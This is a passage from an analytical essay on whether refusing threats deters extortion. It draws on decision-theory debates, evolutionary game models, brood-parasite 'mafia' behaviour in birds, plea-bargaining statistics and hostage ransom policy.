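If half the targets share the rule, they need to refuse only 40 per cent of the time to deter the threatener, and they can accept a bigger risk that he goes ahead anyway. If 1 per cent share it, they can't deter him even by refusing every time, and each ten-percentage-point increase in how often they refuse adds 9 to their losses.

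Ten followers among 1,000 compliers could still refuse often enough that the threatener gains nothing from threatening the ten. This protects them if he is willing to exempt them and can do so without tempting the compliers to refuse. Otherwise, he loses a little on the ten and collects 10,000 from the rest.

Followers of the rule need accurate information about the threatener. Suppose half the targets refuse 40 per cent of the time because they believe he loses 40 by punishing someone, when he loses only 10. It would then take a refusal rate of 50 per cent to stop him, not 20. He goes ahead, and each follower loses 46 on average instead of 10. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright. That advice is dangerous in a group made up mostly of compliers, because the number of others who will refuse matters more to a resister than the threatener's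 payoffs.

Repeated demands are another difficulty. One reader pointed out that a player who treats each offer separately can expect a series of unfair offers until she happens to accept one. The reader suggested that, after rejecting the first offer, she could refuse any later one that was worse than fair. Samin replied that a proposer could exploit this rule too, by demanding nine-tenths, getting it about half the time, and settling for an equal split otherwise, for an average of about 7 out of 10. He suggested rejecting such a proposer's first offer, explaining the rule to him, and applying it only to an offer that he can't follow with another. The reader wasn't convinced, because people sometimes have honest reasons to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

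Prosecutors also improve their offers, sometimes just before trial. If a defendant independently refuses each demand with a probability of one in five, and the prosecutor asks twice before punishing her, she refuses both times only 4 per cent of the time. With the same payoffs as before, he gains an average of 8 per defendant by making the threat. The probability of refusal therefore has to apply to the whole case, from the first offer to the last.

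It is also hard to show others that a refusal followed a rule. When a reader asked how to do this without being accused of gambling with lives, Samin suggested publishing statistics about one's past decisions. He conceded that never giving in might make more sense for some real threats. A defendant who faces a prosecutor once has no statistics to publish, so the prosecutor would have to learn the rule from the record of a whole class of defendants.

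### When the threat comes anyway

Schwarz thinks theories like FDT go wrong even in the simple case. He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The target is certain he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz says the target should obviously pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, since this target has already received one and can't change that.

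The example depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. If ruin would cost $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the chance of a mistaken threat is below one in a million. Against a blackmailer who wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, so the FDT agent pays the dollar, as Schwarz recommends.

The remaining disagreement between the theories is starker in a group. Refusal by the 126 UDT agents has a 91 per cent chance of stopping the threat. In the other 9 per cent of cases the threat arrives, and they can infer that too few of the other targets were going to refuse. Each could still pay 10, but UDT requires them to refuse and lose 100 each, which is 11,340 more in total than if they had all paid.

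A commenter on Schwarz's post defends FDT by arguing that such cases are rarer than the ones in which FDT agents do better. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is which theory gives good results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, the 126 should pay once they have been threatened. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one, and says neither side can establish its view of the $1 case from neutral premises.

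Another reply, which a commenter passed on from LessWrong, is that the person reading the blackmail letter can't be sure he is real. He may be a hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's prediction, and he probably is if he refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The LessWrong reply is even weaker for group threats. A prosecutor who knows that about 90 per cent of defendants settle doesn't have to imagine any particular defendant, so a defendant may have no hypothetical version that she could turn out to be.

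In a later post, Schwarz distinguishes deciding from carrying out a plan. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent might bind herself in advance to an act she would otherwise have reason to avoid. When the time came, she would be blindly executing the plan, not making a decision. On this account, the 126 could rationally end up refusing if they had bound themselves beforehand. If they first thought about it after the threat arrived, they should pay.

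### Pride as a substitute

Schwarz also thinks that people can resist blackmail without FDT. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit, he should refuse according to CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. Schwarz says that in a world like ours, he would build a successful agent by giving a follower of CDT some concern for others, and that a vengeful streak would keep blackmailers away as effectively as FDT does.

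In the running example, a target would have to value defiance at more than 90 to refuse a demand for 10 when the punishment is 100. If she does, she refuses whether or not her refusal can stop the threat. Among 1,000 compliers this gets her punished, whereas a UDT agent would pay. But pride can make a group's resistance less fragile. A UDT agent refuses only if she believes that enough others will, so a few pessimists can start a collapse in resistance. Proud people refuse whatever they believe about each other, and 203 of them would make the threat unprofitable.

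### Does the threat punish people for their decision theory?

Schwarz's other objection is that FDT agents do badly if someone sets out to punish them. If a powerful person offered FDT agents only bad and worse options, but offered followers of CDT excellent ones, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say that no theory is safe from someone who punishes people for using it. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma. Schwarz replies that they have no neutral definition of fairness, and that their claim is true only on a reading tailored to FDT.

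Armstrong's prosecutor punishes anyone who refuses to settle, for whatever reason, and lets off anyone who settles. When he makes examples of UDT agents, he is therefore punishing their refusal rather than their decision theory. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard that is fair, and a UDT agent who settles when her policy isn't pivotal does as well as a follower of CDT. His treatment of them would be unfair only if he punished people he knew to be UDT agents even when they settled. He would have little reason to, because the other targets would learn that settling doesn't keep them safe.

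A third example of Schwarz's is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT.

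Something similar could happen to a defendant if the prosecutor sets this year's policy by looking at how many people refused last year. Nothing she does can change last year's figures. But if last year's defendants included many FDT agents who reasoned as she does, FDT tells her to imagine their choices changing along with hers, and so to count the lighter policy that would have followed as a benefit of refusing. If the prosecutor has already adopted the harsh policy, she goes to trial for a benefit she won't receive.

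### Threateners can ignore policies too

All the arguments for refusing assume that the threatener responds to the target's policy. DiGiovanni thinks people often take this for granted. In his example, bargaining, a common suggestion is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does the same, or if the other side treats the policy as fixed and chooses its best response. But the person who commits doesn't adapt to the other side's policy in that way, because doing so would make her exploitable. The other side may see the same danger and refuse to adapt to her policy.

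*The Blackmail Equation* shows how much a threatener can gain by committing first. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess, although the revelation would ruin him too. If he can credibly commit and she always makes the best response, she pays, so he never has to carry out the threat. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace and sell his children into slavery, and he still wouldn't have to do either.

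*Can a pre-commitment to not give in to blackmail be...* describes a case in which both sides try to commit. A new mayor considers having himself hypnotised so that he can't give in to blackmail. He then receives a video in which a crime boss has himself hypnotised to blackmail the mayor even if the mayor has been hypnotised to refuse. Hypnosis would now only guarantee that the mayor refuses and is punished, so he does better to give in. The post asks whether whoever commits first wins, and whether the mayor could respond by acting as though he had committed earlier to ignoring the boss's commitment, though the boss could then do the same.

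UDT doesn't settle who should yield. DiGiovanni argues that if both sides are updateless, each avoids letting its choice depend on the other's demand, so they play Chicken, with both choosing at once. With the figures used here, a threatener should commit to ignoring the target's policy if he is more than 80 per cent confident that she will give in. She should commit to refusing if she is more than 90 per cent confident that he can be deterred. Both may be that confident before they learn anything about each other, and if both commit, she loses 100 and he loses 40.

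Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off between letting future actions depend on a piece of information and refusing to. If a target lets her choice depend on whether the threatener has committed himself, she can avoid pointless punishment, but she gives him a reason to commit. Ignoring that information removes the reason, but she gets punished if he has committed anyway.

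Samin answers that a target can avoid making decisions in a way that encourages others to become rigid. Under his probabilistic rule, a proposer who insists on keeping $9 out of $10 gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by being rigid. But a threatener can apply the same reasoning to targets who rigidly refuse. When a reader suggested that an agent might moderate its demands after seeing that the other side would reject high ones, DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand could make the same argument about the other side's refusals.

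A commenter on Samin's post said that the two sides' problems look symmetric at first and that something else has to decide between them. Cooperation among the targets might help them, though the commenter thought other factors could favour the threatener. If the targets don't cooperate, threatening a group gives the threatener an advantage. He profits from ignoring their policies as long as he is right that more than 80 per cent of them will pay, and he can check this against how earlier targets behaved. If 1,000 out of 1,010 pay, he can ignore the other ten and still come out 9,600 ahead. Refusing makes sense for each of those ten only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that it will make him leave her alone, and her only evidence is that he is still threatening everyone.

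## Do resisters die out or spread when extortion is common?

The rival decision theories assume that a target chooses her policy, but many people copy a neighbour who seems to be doing well or keep the habits they grew up with, and animals inherit much of what they do. In such a population, a policy becomes common if those who follow it do better than the rest. This puts refusal at a disadvantage. If enough targets refuse, extortion stops being profitable and all targets gain, including those who always gave in, but only the refusers are punished. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good, and expect too few people to contribute to it.

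### Nine out of ten

Zack Davis's story *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, which grew out of an email by Jessica Taylor, describes a population of this kind. Agents meet in random pairs, and each names a number between 0 and 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they named; otherwise both get nothing. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, who behave like their parents.

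The original inhabitants are the ceedeetee (CDT, spelled as it sounds), who name 5 when they meet one another. Then 9-bots arrive and always name 9. A ceedeetee who meets a 9-bot names 1, reasoning that 1 is better than nothing.

If *x* is the share of ceedeetee, they average 5*x* + (1 − *x*), while the 9-bots average 9*x*, because two 9-bots who meet get nothing. The first 9-bots average nearly 9 while the ceedeetee average nearly 5, so the 9-bots multiply until the two averages are equal, at *x* = 1/5. Everyone then averages 1.8, extortionists and victims alike, whereas the ceedeetee averaged 5 before the 9-bots arrived.

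### Why refusal loses ground

Davis's story has no plain resisters, but we can add them by supposing that some agents name 5 to everybody and so get nothing from a 9-bot.

| Ceedeetee / resisters / 9-bots | Ceedeetee's average | Resister's average | 9-bot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% / a few / 80% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

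The 9-bots spread in the first row and die out in the second. The resisters cause this difference, but they earn less than the ceedeetees in both rows. The gap always equals the share of 9-bots, because a ceedeetee gets 1 from each 9-bot she meets and a resister gets 0. So as long as any 9-bots are left, resisters become less common relative to ceedeetees.

When 9-bots are rare, they can spread only if fewer than four-ninths of the population, about 44 per cent, are resisters. Compared with an equal split, a 9-bot gains 4 when it meets a ceedeetee and loses 5 when it meets a resister, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 5). The formula for *r\**, the share of refusals that makes a group threat unprofitable, gives the same figure.

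A population above that share is safe, but selection does not keep it there. Once the 9-bots have gone, resisters and ceedeetee both earn 5, so their shares drift at random. If the resisters drift below 44 per cent, the next 9-bots to arrive will spread. The resisters then decline faster than the ceedeetee and die out, leaving a population of one-fifth ceedeetee and four-fifths 9-bots. As the third row shows, any resisters who arrive later earn 1.0 while everyone else earns 1.8.

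One of Davis's readers proposed that some of the ceedeetee commit themselves to naming 5, and pointed out that in any mixture of 9-bots and these committed agents, the 9-bots get nothing and disappear. This happens only because nobody in the mixture gives in.

### What Funk-tunul does instead

Davis's heroine, a ceedeetee called Funk-tunul, gets ahead another way, by extorting other ceedeetee. She tells them she will name 9, and they name 1, just as they would for a 9-bot. But when she meets a 9-bot, she names 1. She averages 2.6 while everyone else averages 1.8. If she refused the 9-bots, she would get only 1.8 too, so her success also depends on giving in to them.

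Her descendants split equally with one another and keep extorting the ceedeetee. In the story, they start refusing the 9-bots once the family is large enough. Davis admitted in a comment that he glossed over this step because his assumptions didn't give him the result he needed. A descendant who refuses gives up 1 for every 9-bot she meets, however large her family is.

A reader suggested fixing this by supposing that the descendants care about how fast they multiply relative to the 9-bots, rather than about their own payoffs. By that measure, refusing helps the family once it makes up about 7 per cent of the population, assuming it has displaced the other two types in proportion. If the measure is instead the family's share of the whole population, refusing helps when the family already receives more than a tenth of all payoffs, because each refusal destroys 10, of which 1 would have gone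 to the family and 9 to the 9-bot.

Even then, the whole family has to refuse. A descendant who quietly keeps naming 1 benefits as much as the others from the decline of the 9-bots and earns more in the meantime, so her descendants will gradually replace theirs.

Davis suggests that it would help if the descendants could meet one another more often than chance allows, and resisters could do the same. When four-fifths of the population are 9-bots, a plain resister who spends a share *a* of her meetings with other resisters averages 1 + 4*a*, which is more than 1.8 if *a* is above one-fifth. But a member of her circle who gave in to 9-bots outside it would average even more. Meeting mostly one another therefore protects resisters' refusal only if they keep members who give in out of the circle, which takes deliberate coordination.

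### Bargainers who insist on half

Extorting Ceedeetee is profitable because they adapt to whatever the other side demands. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied whether adaptable bargainers survive. His "obstinate" agents make the same demand of everyone, while "sophisticated" agents recognise an opponent's strategy and adjust to it. If the amount to be divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. A working paper with the same title, Ellingsen (1995), describes the winning strategy as accepting any share of at least one half and rejecting anything smaller.

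This result is much better for resisters than the one in Davis's model. In a population where everyone insists on half, a newcomer who demands 9 gets nothing, so greed can't spread. A sophisticated newcomer gets 5, the same as everyone else, so she has no advantage.

But she has no disadvantage either, so the same kind of drift as before is possible. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, study what happens when people imitate whoever is successful, and argue that agents who respond to their opponents can destabilise the equal split.

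Insisting on half also works less well when the amount is uncertain. If there is sometimes only 8 to divide, two people who both hold out for 5 get nothing, while someone who adapts to a demand for 5 can still take the remaining 3. Ellingsen found that flexible bargainers survive if the amount is uncertain enough. Greedy bargainers can then take advantage of them, which brings back the risk of conflict.

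### Extortion in a repeated game

Davis's 9-bots can't adjust to other players. A cleverer extortionist might reward compliance a little, so that giving in is the best reply. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) examined such strategies in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, using a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player then gets 2 per round if both always help, and 0 if neither does.

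An extortion strategy guarantees that a player's gain, compared with what they would get if neither player helped, is a fixed multiple χ of the other player's gain, whatever the other player does. Suppose helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the other player 3. One strategy with χ = 3 is then to help with a probability of 60 per cent if the other player helped in the last round, and never otherwise. Against a partner who always helps, the extortioner gets 3 and loses 0.6 on average, a gain of 2.4. The partner gets 1.8 on average and loses 1, a gain of 0.8. She would get 0 if she stopped helping, so always helping is her best reply.

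Within one population, this doesn't last. As extortioners become more common, they meet one another more often, and when two of them meet, each gets 0. They also do badly among players of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that helps if both players did the same thing in the last round and otherwise doesn't. With the figures above, an extortioner gets 0.92 per round against such a player, who gets 0.31. But two win-stay players get 2 each, so an extortioner who arrives in a large population of them gets far less than they do.

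Small populations are different because a player's success depends on doing better than her few rivals. The last win-stay player left among extortioners gets 0.31 from each of them. Each extortioner gets 0.92 from her and nothing from the others, so each averages 0.46 if there are two extortioners, which is more than she gets, but only 0.23 if there are four. Hilbe and colleagues show that win-stay players always have the higher payoff when the population is larger than 1 + χ, here 4. When they let players adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round, extortion had good prospects only in populations of up to about ten.

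A small population can help resisters for the same reason. In Davis's game, refusing a 9-bot increases an agent's share of the next generation if she was receiving more than a tenth of all payoffs, and the average member receives more than that when the population is smaller than ten.

Extortion also lasts if extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, as prosecutors and defendants do, because extortioners then never meet each other. But once the victims have learned to help every time, an extortioner would gain even more by never helping, and if he does that, the victims have no reason to continue. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, and found neither side could extort the other when both evolved at a similar speed. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts and did well at first. The hosts changed too slowly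 to exploit each improvement, came to use extortion, and eventually took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect.

Adapting slowly can probably help targets as well as extortioners. If targets are slow to abandon refusal and threateners quickly drop threats that lose money, the threateners may give up first. But a prosecutor's office that keeps its habits for decades has the advantage of slowness over defendants who are new each time.

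### Birds that punish refusal

In these games, an agent who refuses loses the benefit of a deal, but nobody sets out to punish her. Some birds, however, do seem to punish refusal. Brood parasites such as cuckoos and cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that hosts accept them because the parasite destroys the nests of those that throw its eggs out. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

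To test whether resistance is punished, the ecologist Manuel Soler and his colleagues removed the eggs that great spotted cuckoos had laid in magpie nests in Spain. When they returned, more than half of the nests had been completely destroyed, and in several others the eggs were smashed or the chicks injured, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*. Nests where the cuckoo egg stayed suffered less damage.

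In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) put the nest boxes of prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois on greased poles to keep out nest predators other than brown-headed cowbirds. An entrance 44 millimetres wide let in both warblers and cowbirds, and one of 32 millimetres kept the cowbirds out. The warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs on the day the warbler began to incubate.

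| Treatment | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbird egg left, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| No cowbird egg laid, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg removed, entrance then narrowed | 16 | 0% |
| Entrance narrow from the start | 16 | 0% |

The fourth group is the important control, because its nests would also have failed if the warblers had deserted them because someone had taken an egg, or if handling had attracted predators. Hoover and Robinson didn't see cowbirds destroy the nests, but it is hard to see what else could have got through the wide entrance and not the narrow one.

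Nests from which researchers removed the cowbird egg produced 60 per cent fewer young warblers than nests where it stayed. Of the nests without the egg, 44 per cent survived, compared with 94 per cent of those that kept it. Based on these survival rates alone, a warbler does better to accept a cowbird egg if she can still raise at least 47 per cent of the young she would have had without it.

Cowbirds benefit directly from destroying a warbler's nest, even if no other warbler sees the damage, so they are not quite making an example of the victim. The victim usually builds another nest, and cowbirds laid in 85 per cent of these replacements, compared with 36 per cent of other nests begun at the same time. Some hostage-takers similarly benefit directly from the publicity when a negotiation fails.

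### Is it really retaliation?

Warblers without a cowbird egg in their nest had refused nothing, so the 20 per cent rate among those nests suggests another explanation, called farming. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it may destroy it so that the host starts again. But farming alone would not explain why cowbirds destroyed nests nearly three times as often after an ejection, and Hoover and Robinson conclude that cowbirds both farm and retaliate.

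Cowbirds may also retaliate only in some places. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, analysed records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Juncos were more likely to raise young when the cowbird egg was removed, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The study was not a planned experiment, and retaliation may not have had time to evolve there because cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s. Turner and colleagues also point out that some species, such as the American robin, regularly eject cowbird eggs without being punished.

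The juncos may have had too little to lose. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced even one young junco, so accepting the egg was hardly better than losing the nest. But an earlier study found much higher junco survival alongside cowbirds, so this may not be true everywhere.

The oldest objection is that a parasite gains little by punishing a host that rejects its egg. The egg is already gone, and watching nests takes effort. If punishment makes hosts more willing to accept eggs, every other parasite in the area benefits too. Punishing refusal would then be a public good among parasites, open to free-riding just as refusal is among hosts.

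*Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) models parasites that return to the same host after destroying its nest. Some hosts accept a parasite's egg at once, some always reject it, and some reject it the first time but accept after retaliation. Some parasites retaliate and return, while others move on when a host rejects their egg. Retaliators benefit from destroying a nest when the host then accepts and raises their next egg.

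The mix of host and parasite strategies never settles. When few parasites retaliate, hosts that reject the first egg do best. As these hosts become common, parasites gain by retaliating, because the hosts then accept the next egg. Once retaliators are common, hosts do better to accept the first egg and avoid having their nests ruined. Retaliation then brings no benefit, so parasites that don't retaliate take over again, and hosts go back to rejecting the first egg. If a retaliator can lay nine eggs in a season for every ten that a non-retaliator lays, retaliating is the better strategy as long as fewer than about 68 per cent of hosts accept the first egg.

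Hosts that always reject do worse than those that give in after one punishment whenever any retaliators are present, and equally well when there are none. In the simple version of the model, hosts that always reject therefore disappear, and refusal survives only among those that reject until they are punished. If all hosts always rejected, neither kind of parasite could reproduce, but hosts can't reach that state because each step towards it favours those that give in.

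A competing model found that hosts should reject every egg. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, attribute the disagreement to that model's assumption that retaliators are no more likely than other parasites to return to the same host. A retaliator that doesn't return can't benefit from having taught the host to accept. They also added farmers to their own model and still found cycles. Farming doesn't make hosts accept eggs, because a farmer destroys the nest before laying an egg there. Cycles also require that rejecting an egg harms the host less than raising the chick. Otherwise, hosts accept whether or not any parasite retaliates.

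### When targets can think

Some of this applies to people, because people imitate. In Kolokoltsov's model of one big player pressing many small ones, the small players meet at random, compare payoffs and sometimes switch to the strategy of whoever did better, rather than calculating which is best. In the earlier group of 1,010 targets, compliers lose 10 and punished resisters lose 100, so while the threat continues, a target who copies whichever of two neighbours lost less will learn to comply. If more than 20 per cent refuse, the threatener stays away and neither compliers nor resisters lose anything. People who have never been threatened then have no evidence that refusal is worth preserving, and it may fade until the threat returns.

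According to one argument, a large family of resisters should refuse because refusing harms extortionists more than it harms the family. This is harder to apply to people because the argument depends on relative numbers, and a defendant facing ten years in prison doesn't gain by leaving the prosecutor even worse off. Several of Davis's readers also doubted that his story shows one decision theory beating another. Funk-tunul gets her way by announcing her demand first, and a clever follower of causal decision theory could do that too. One reader asked how the agents recognise one another's type, and what stops the ceedeetee from hiding theirs.

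When resistance is inherited, resisters must survive punishment while they are rare before selection can make them common. Reasoning lets targets avoid this problem. People who can estimate how many others will refuse may comply while there are too few for refusal to work, then refuse once there are enough, so they never fall behind the compliers.

Suppose exactly 203 of the 1,010 targets refuse, just enough to keep the threatener away, and he would notice if even one gave up. A resister who understands this keeps refusing, because if she gave up, the threat would return and she would lose 10. But selection would favour giving up, because she would lose only 10 while the 202 remaining resisters lost 100 each, so others would copy her.

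## What has happened to people who refused?

In the models, a few resisters among many compliers suffer for refusing and do little to weaken the threat. Real cases are harder to interpret, because people who refuse usually differ from people who give in, and may fare differently for that reason alone. It also matters whether someone other than the threatener imposes the punishment or can block it. In American plea bargaining a court imposes the punishment, while kidnappers need nobody's approval to carry out their threats. When President Donald Trump issued orders against large law firms in 2025, the firms that refused his terms persuaded judges to block the orders, in some cases within days.

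### How many defendants go to trial?

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 federal cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Defendants pleaded guilty in 97.7 per cent of them and went to trial in 2.3 per cent. The usual national figure for state courts is from 2006, when 94 per cent of people sentenced for state felonies had pleaded guilty, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

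These figures cover only people who were sentenced, so they leave out everyone who refused and was not convicted. John Gramlich of the Pew Research Center (2023) counted all federal defendants whose cases ended in the 2022 fiscal year. About 89.5 per cent pleaded guilty, 8.2 per cent had their cases dismissed, 1.9 per cent were convicted at trial and 0.4 per cent were acquitted.

Refusal is much more common for some crimes than for others.

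| Type of federal crime, 2025 | Cases | Share that went to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 25,119 | 0.3% |
| Drug trafficking | 16,222 | 2.1% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,080 | 3.7% |
| Robbery | 1,249 | 5.4% |
| Kidnapping | 146 | 20.5% |
| Murder | 405 | 25.2% |

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's priority list suggests the opposite, since murder defendants are first in line for a trial and so have the most reason to settle. Ellsberg's critical risk may explain the pattern better. Suppose a murder defendant can settle for thirty years and risks forty at trial. The settlement is three-quarters of the sentence she risks, so she should refuse it unless she thinks conviction is at least 75 per cent likely. An immigration defendant who can settle for six months and risks two years should settle even if he thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning.

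### How much longer are sentences after a trial?

*The Trial Penalty* (National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, 2018) reported that in most categories of federal crime, sentences after a trial were on average about three times as long as sentences after a plea. Refusing to plead guilty may not account for the whole difference, because within each category the defendants who go to trial may have committed more serious offenses, and some who plead guilty get shorter sentences for helping to convict somebody else.

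Andrew Kim's *Underestimating the Trial Penalty* (2015) found that federal defendants who lost at trial got sentences 64 per cent longer than similar defendants who pleaded guilty. Part of this gap comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend less prison for defendants who promptly accept responsibility. For a first offender at offence level 30, the usual three-level reduction lowers the bottom of the recommended range from 97 months to 70.

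Comparing only people who were convicted also makes refusal look worse than it is, because some defendants win at trial (about one in six in Gramlich's figures). If losing at trial leads to a sentence 64 per cent longer than pleading guilty, a defendant can expect less time in prison by refusing if she thinks her chance of conviction is below 61 per cent. At the average conviction rate for those trials, 83 per cent, she would expect to serve about 36 per cent more time than if she had pleaded guilty.

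Some defendants may even do better by refusing. In *Is Pleading Really a Bargain?* (2011), David Abrams studied state courts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and concluded that a defendant who cared only about her expected sentence would do substantially better by rejecting the plea bargain. Kim disputes his method. Defendants with weak cases against them have more reason to go to trial, so their success is poor evidence of what would happen to defendants facing stronger cases. In *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* (2025), Hafetz and Allenbaugh argue that most estimates of the trial penalty in white-collar cases are too high.

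Comparing people convicted of the same offence also creates a bias in the other direction. Prosecutors often drop serious charges in return for a plea, so the comparison leaves out the main thing that resisters lose, which is the chance to be convicted of a lesser offence.

### A penalty for trial or a discount for pleading?

The Supreme Court considered an extreme example in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in prison in Kentucky for passing a forged $88.30 cheque. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and said he would otherwise charge Hayes as a habitual criminal. That charge carried a mandatory life sentence because Hayes had two earlier felony convictions. Hayes refused the offer, the prosecutor added the charge, and Hayes was sentenced to life in prison.

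The Court upheld the sentence five to four. The majority agreed that a state may not punish someone for using a legal right, but held that plea bargaining does not do this as long as the accused is free to accept or reject the offer.

Critics call the gap between the two sentences a trial penalty, while defenders call it a discount for pleading guilty. The same figures fit both descriptions, since if the sentence after trial is 64 per cent longer than the sentence after a plea, the sentence after a plea is 39 per cent shorter. Which description is right depends on what would have happened without any bargaining, the baseline problem that Nozick and his critics struggled with. The prosecutor offered Hayes a very large discount if he would have sought a life sentence anyway, but punished Hayes for refusing if he would have been content with the forgery charge.

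The prosecutor in Hayes's case seems to have made a threat rather than given a warning. He already had the evidence for the heavier charge when he first brought the case, and he admitted that he had threatened to bring that charge to get a guilty plea.

Defenders of plea bargaining deny that this makes it blackmail. In *The Prosecutor and the Gunman*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer (1979) responded to the comparison between a prosecutor and a robber who demands money at gunpoint. The robber threatens to do something he has no right to do, whereas the prosecutor threatens to bring a charge that the law allows and that he must still prove. On this view, a plea deal should be judged against the legal sentence for the crime, so a guilty defendant who gets less has received a favour.

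They also argue that defendants benefit. Frank Easterbrook (1983), in *Criminal Procedure as a Market System*, compares plea bargaining to other voluntary exchanges. A defendant can always insist on a trial, so she will settle only if she prefers the deal, and prosecutors can use the time they save to pursue other crimes. There also has to be some gap between the sentence after a plea and the sentence after a trial for anyone to plead guilty. If the sentence were the same either way, a guilty defendant would lose little by going to trial.

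This is a good argument for some gap, but it doesn't justify an unlimited one. A defendant with an 83 per cent chance of conviction would need a discount of only about 17 per cent to make settling worthwhile, less than half of what Kim's estimate implies. The legal sentence may also be a poor baseline. William Stuntz (2004), in *Plea Bargaining and Criminal Law's Disappearing Shadow*, described criminal law as a menu prosecutors can order from. If legislators set long sentences partly to give prosecutors leverage, those sentences don't show what defendants would have faced without bargaining.

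There is little sign that refusals protect later defendants. If 2.3 per cent of defendants refuse to the end, the earlier formula implies that prosecutors would give up the practice only if they lost more than 42 times as much from each trial as they gain from each plea. Some defendants may get better terms by holding out until the last minute, but the figures don't show how many.

### What happens to hostages whose governments refuse?

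A defendant who refuses a plea bargain is the one who goes to prison, but when a government refuses to pay a ransom, the punishment falls on the hostage. The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens. Several other European governments have reportedly paid, although they usually deny it.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 paper by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman for the think tank New America, covers 1,185 cases since 2001 in which militants, terrorists or pirates took a Westerner hostage. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25 per cent of the Americans.

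Ransom policy probably explains a good part of this difference, but not all of it, because some groups want to kill Americans for political reasons. The Islamic State murdered the journalist James Foley in August 2014, after American air strikes had begun, and presented the killing as a response to them. His death may have brought the group more publicity than killing a citizen of a smaller country would have, so paying ransoms might not have saved every American hostage.

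Rukmini Callimachi's *The Horror Before the Beheadings* (New York Times, 2014) gives stronger evidence that governments' ransom policies mattered. It describes at least 23 foreign hostages whom the Islamic State held together in Syria. She reported that the kidnappers ranked nationalities by how easily they expected to reach a deal, and started with the Spaniards. They killed a Russian hostage and showed the others a film of his body, warning that they would be killed too if their governments didn't pay. Most of the continental Europeans went home after ransom negotiations. The Americans and the British remained, and the group killed most of them.

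The kidnappers made an example of the Russian in Armstrong's sense, but they hoped to influence governments and families outside the prison.

### Do ransoms lead to more kidnappings?

The evidence on whether refusal prevents kidnappings is mixed. Mellon and colleagues found that citizens of countries that make concessions did not seem to be kidnapped disproportionately often. Kidnappers appeared to take whichever Westerners they could get.

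In a 2018 study for the research organisation RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Brian Jenkins also found little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. He thought there could be other good reasons to refuse concessions, such as keeping money from terrorists.

Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, by contrast, concluded in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016) that concessions encourage more kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnappings to change abruptly over time. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations between 2001 and 2013 led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

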